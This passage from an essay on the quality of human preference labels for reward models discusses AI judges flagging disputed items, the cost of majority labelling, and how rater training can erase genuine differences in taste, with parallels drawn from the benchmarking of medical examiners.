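Disagreement among AI judges can also help identify which items need another human opinion. In Nakamura and colleagues' more reliable tasks, the models disagreed more than three times as much on texts that split the researchers as on texts where the researchers were unanimous. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people concentrate on the texts on which the models disagree.

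If an AI judge assists raters directly, they should probably make their own choice before seeing its verdict. Thampy and colleagues report that medical examiners engaged less with a performance when they already knew the expert panel's score. A rater who has seen the AI judge's verdict might likewise stop reading and accept it.

### What better labels cost

The simplest way to reduce random error is to have more people label each pair. If each label matches the usual preference 80% of the time, a majority of three will match it about 90% of the time. But 100,000 labels then cover only about 33,000 pairs, so the reward model learns from fewer kinds of prompt. Even with one label per pair, the model would average out some of the error by pooling similar pairs. Labelling every pair three times is therefore probably wasteful for a large dataset, but doing so for a small random sample would show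 how noisy the labels are.

A less obvious drawback of training is that it can override raters' own preferences. Gorman and Rentsch describe the theory behind frame-of-reference training as one in which the standard that raters are taught replaces the one they had before. This suits a company whose managers all have to apply the same appraisal form. But developers collect preference labels partly to find out what people prefer, and they can't learn that from raters who have been taught which responses to favor.

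Suppose that in a group of careful raters, 73% prefer a brisk reply to a worried question and 27% prefer a gentle one. The developer then trains them with examples that explain why brisk replies are better, and 95% choose the brisk one. Agreement has risen, and the gap between the two replies' scores in the reward model has grown from 1 to 2.9. The labels look much better by the usual measures, but they no longer show that about a quarter of them preferred the gentle reply before training.

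Medical educators face a similar problem when examiners give the same performance different marks. Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, contrast the view that these differences are errors with the view that they are legitimate differences between experts. The first view dominates in high-stakes exams, where students need to face the same standard whoever examines them.

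Preference labelling needs both views because its questions vary. Raters can learn to check a dose or a citation without giving up any preference worth keeping. For questions of tone, training could be limited to explaining the task and having raters practise reading both answers to the end, without showing them example verdicts. To test whether training also changes raters' preferences about tone, a developer could have a random half of new raters skip the part about tone, then compare how often each half prefers brisk replies to gentle ones.
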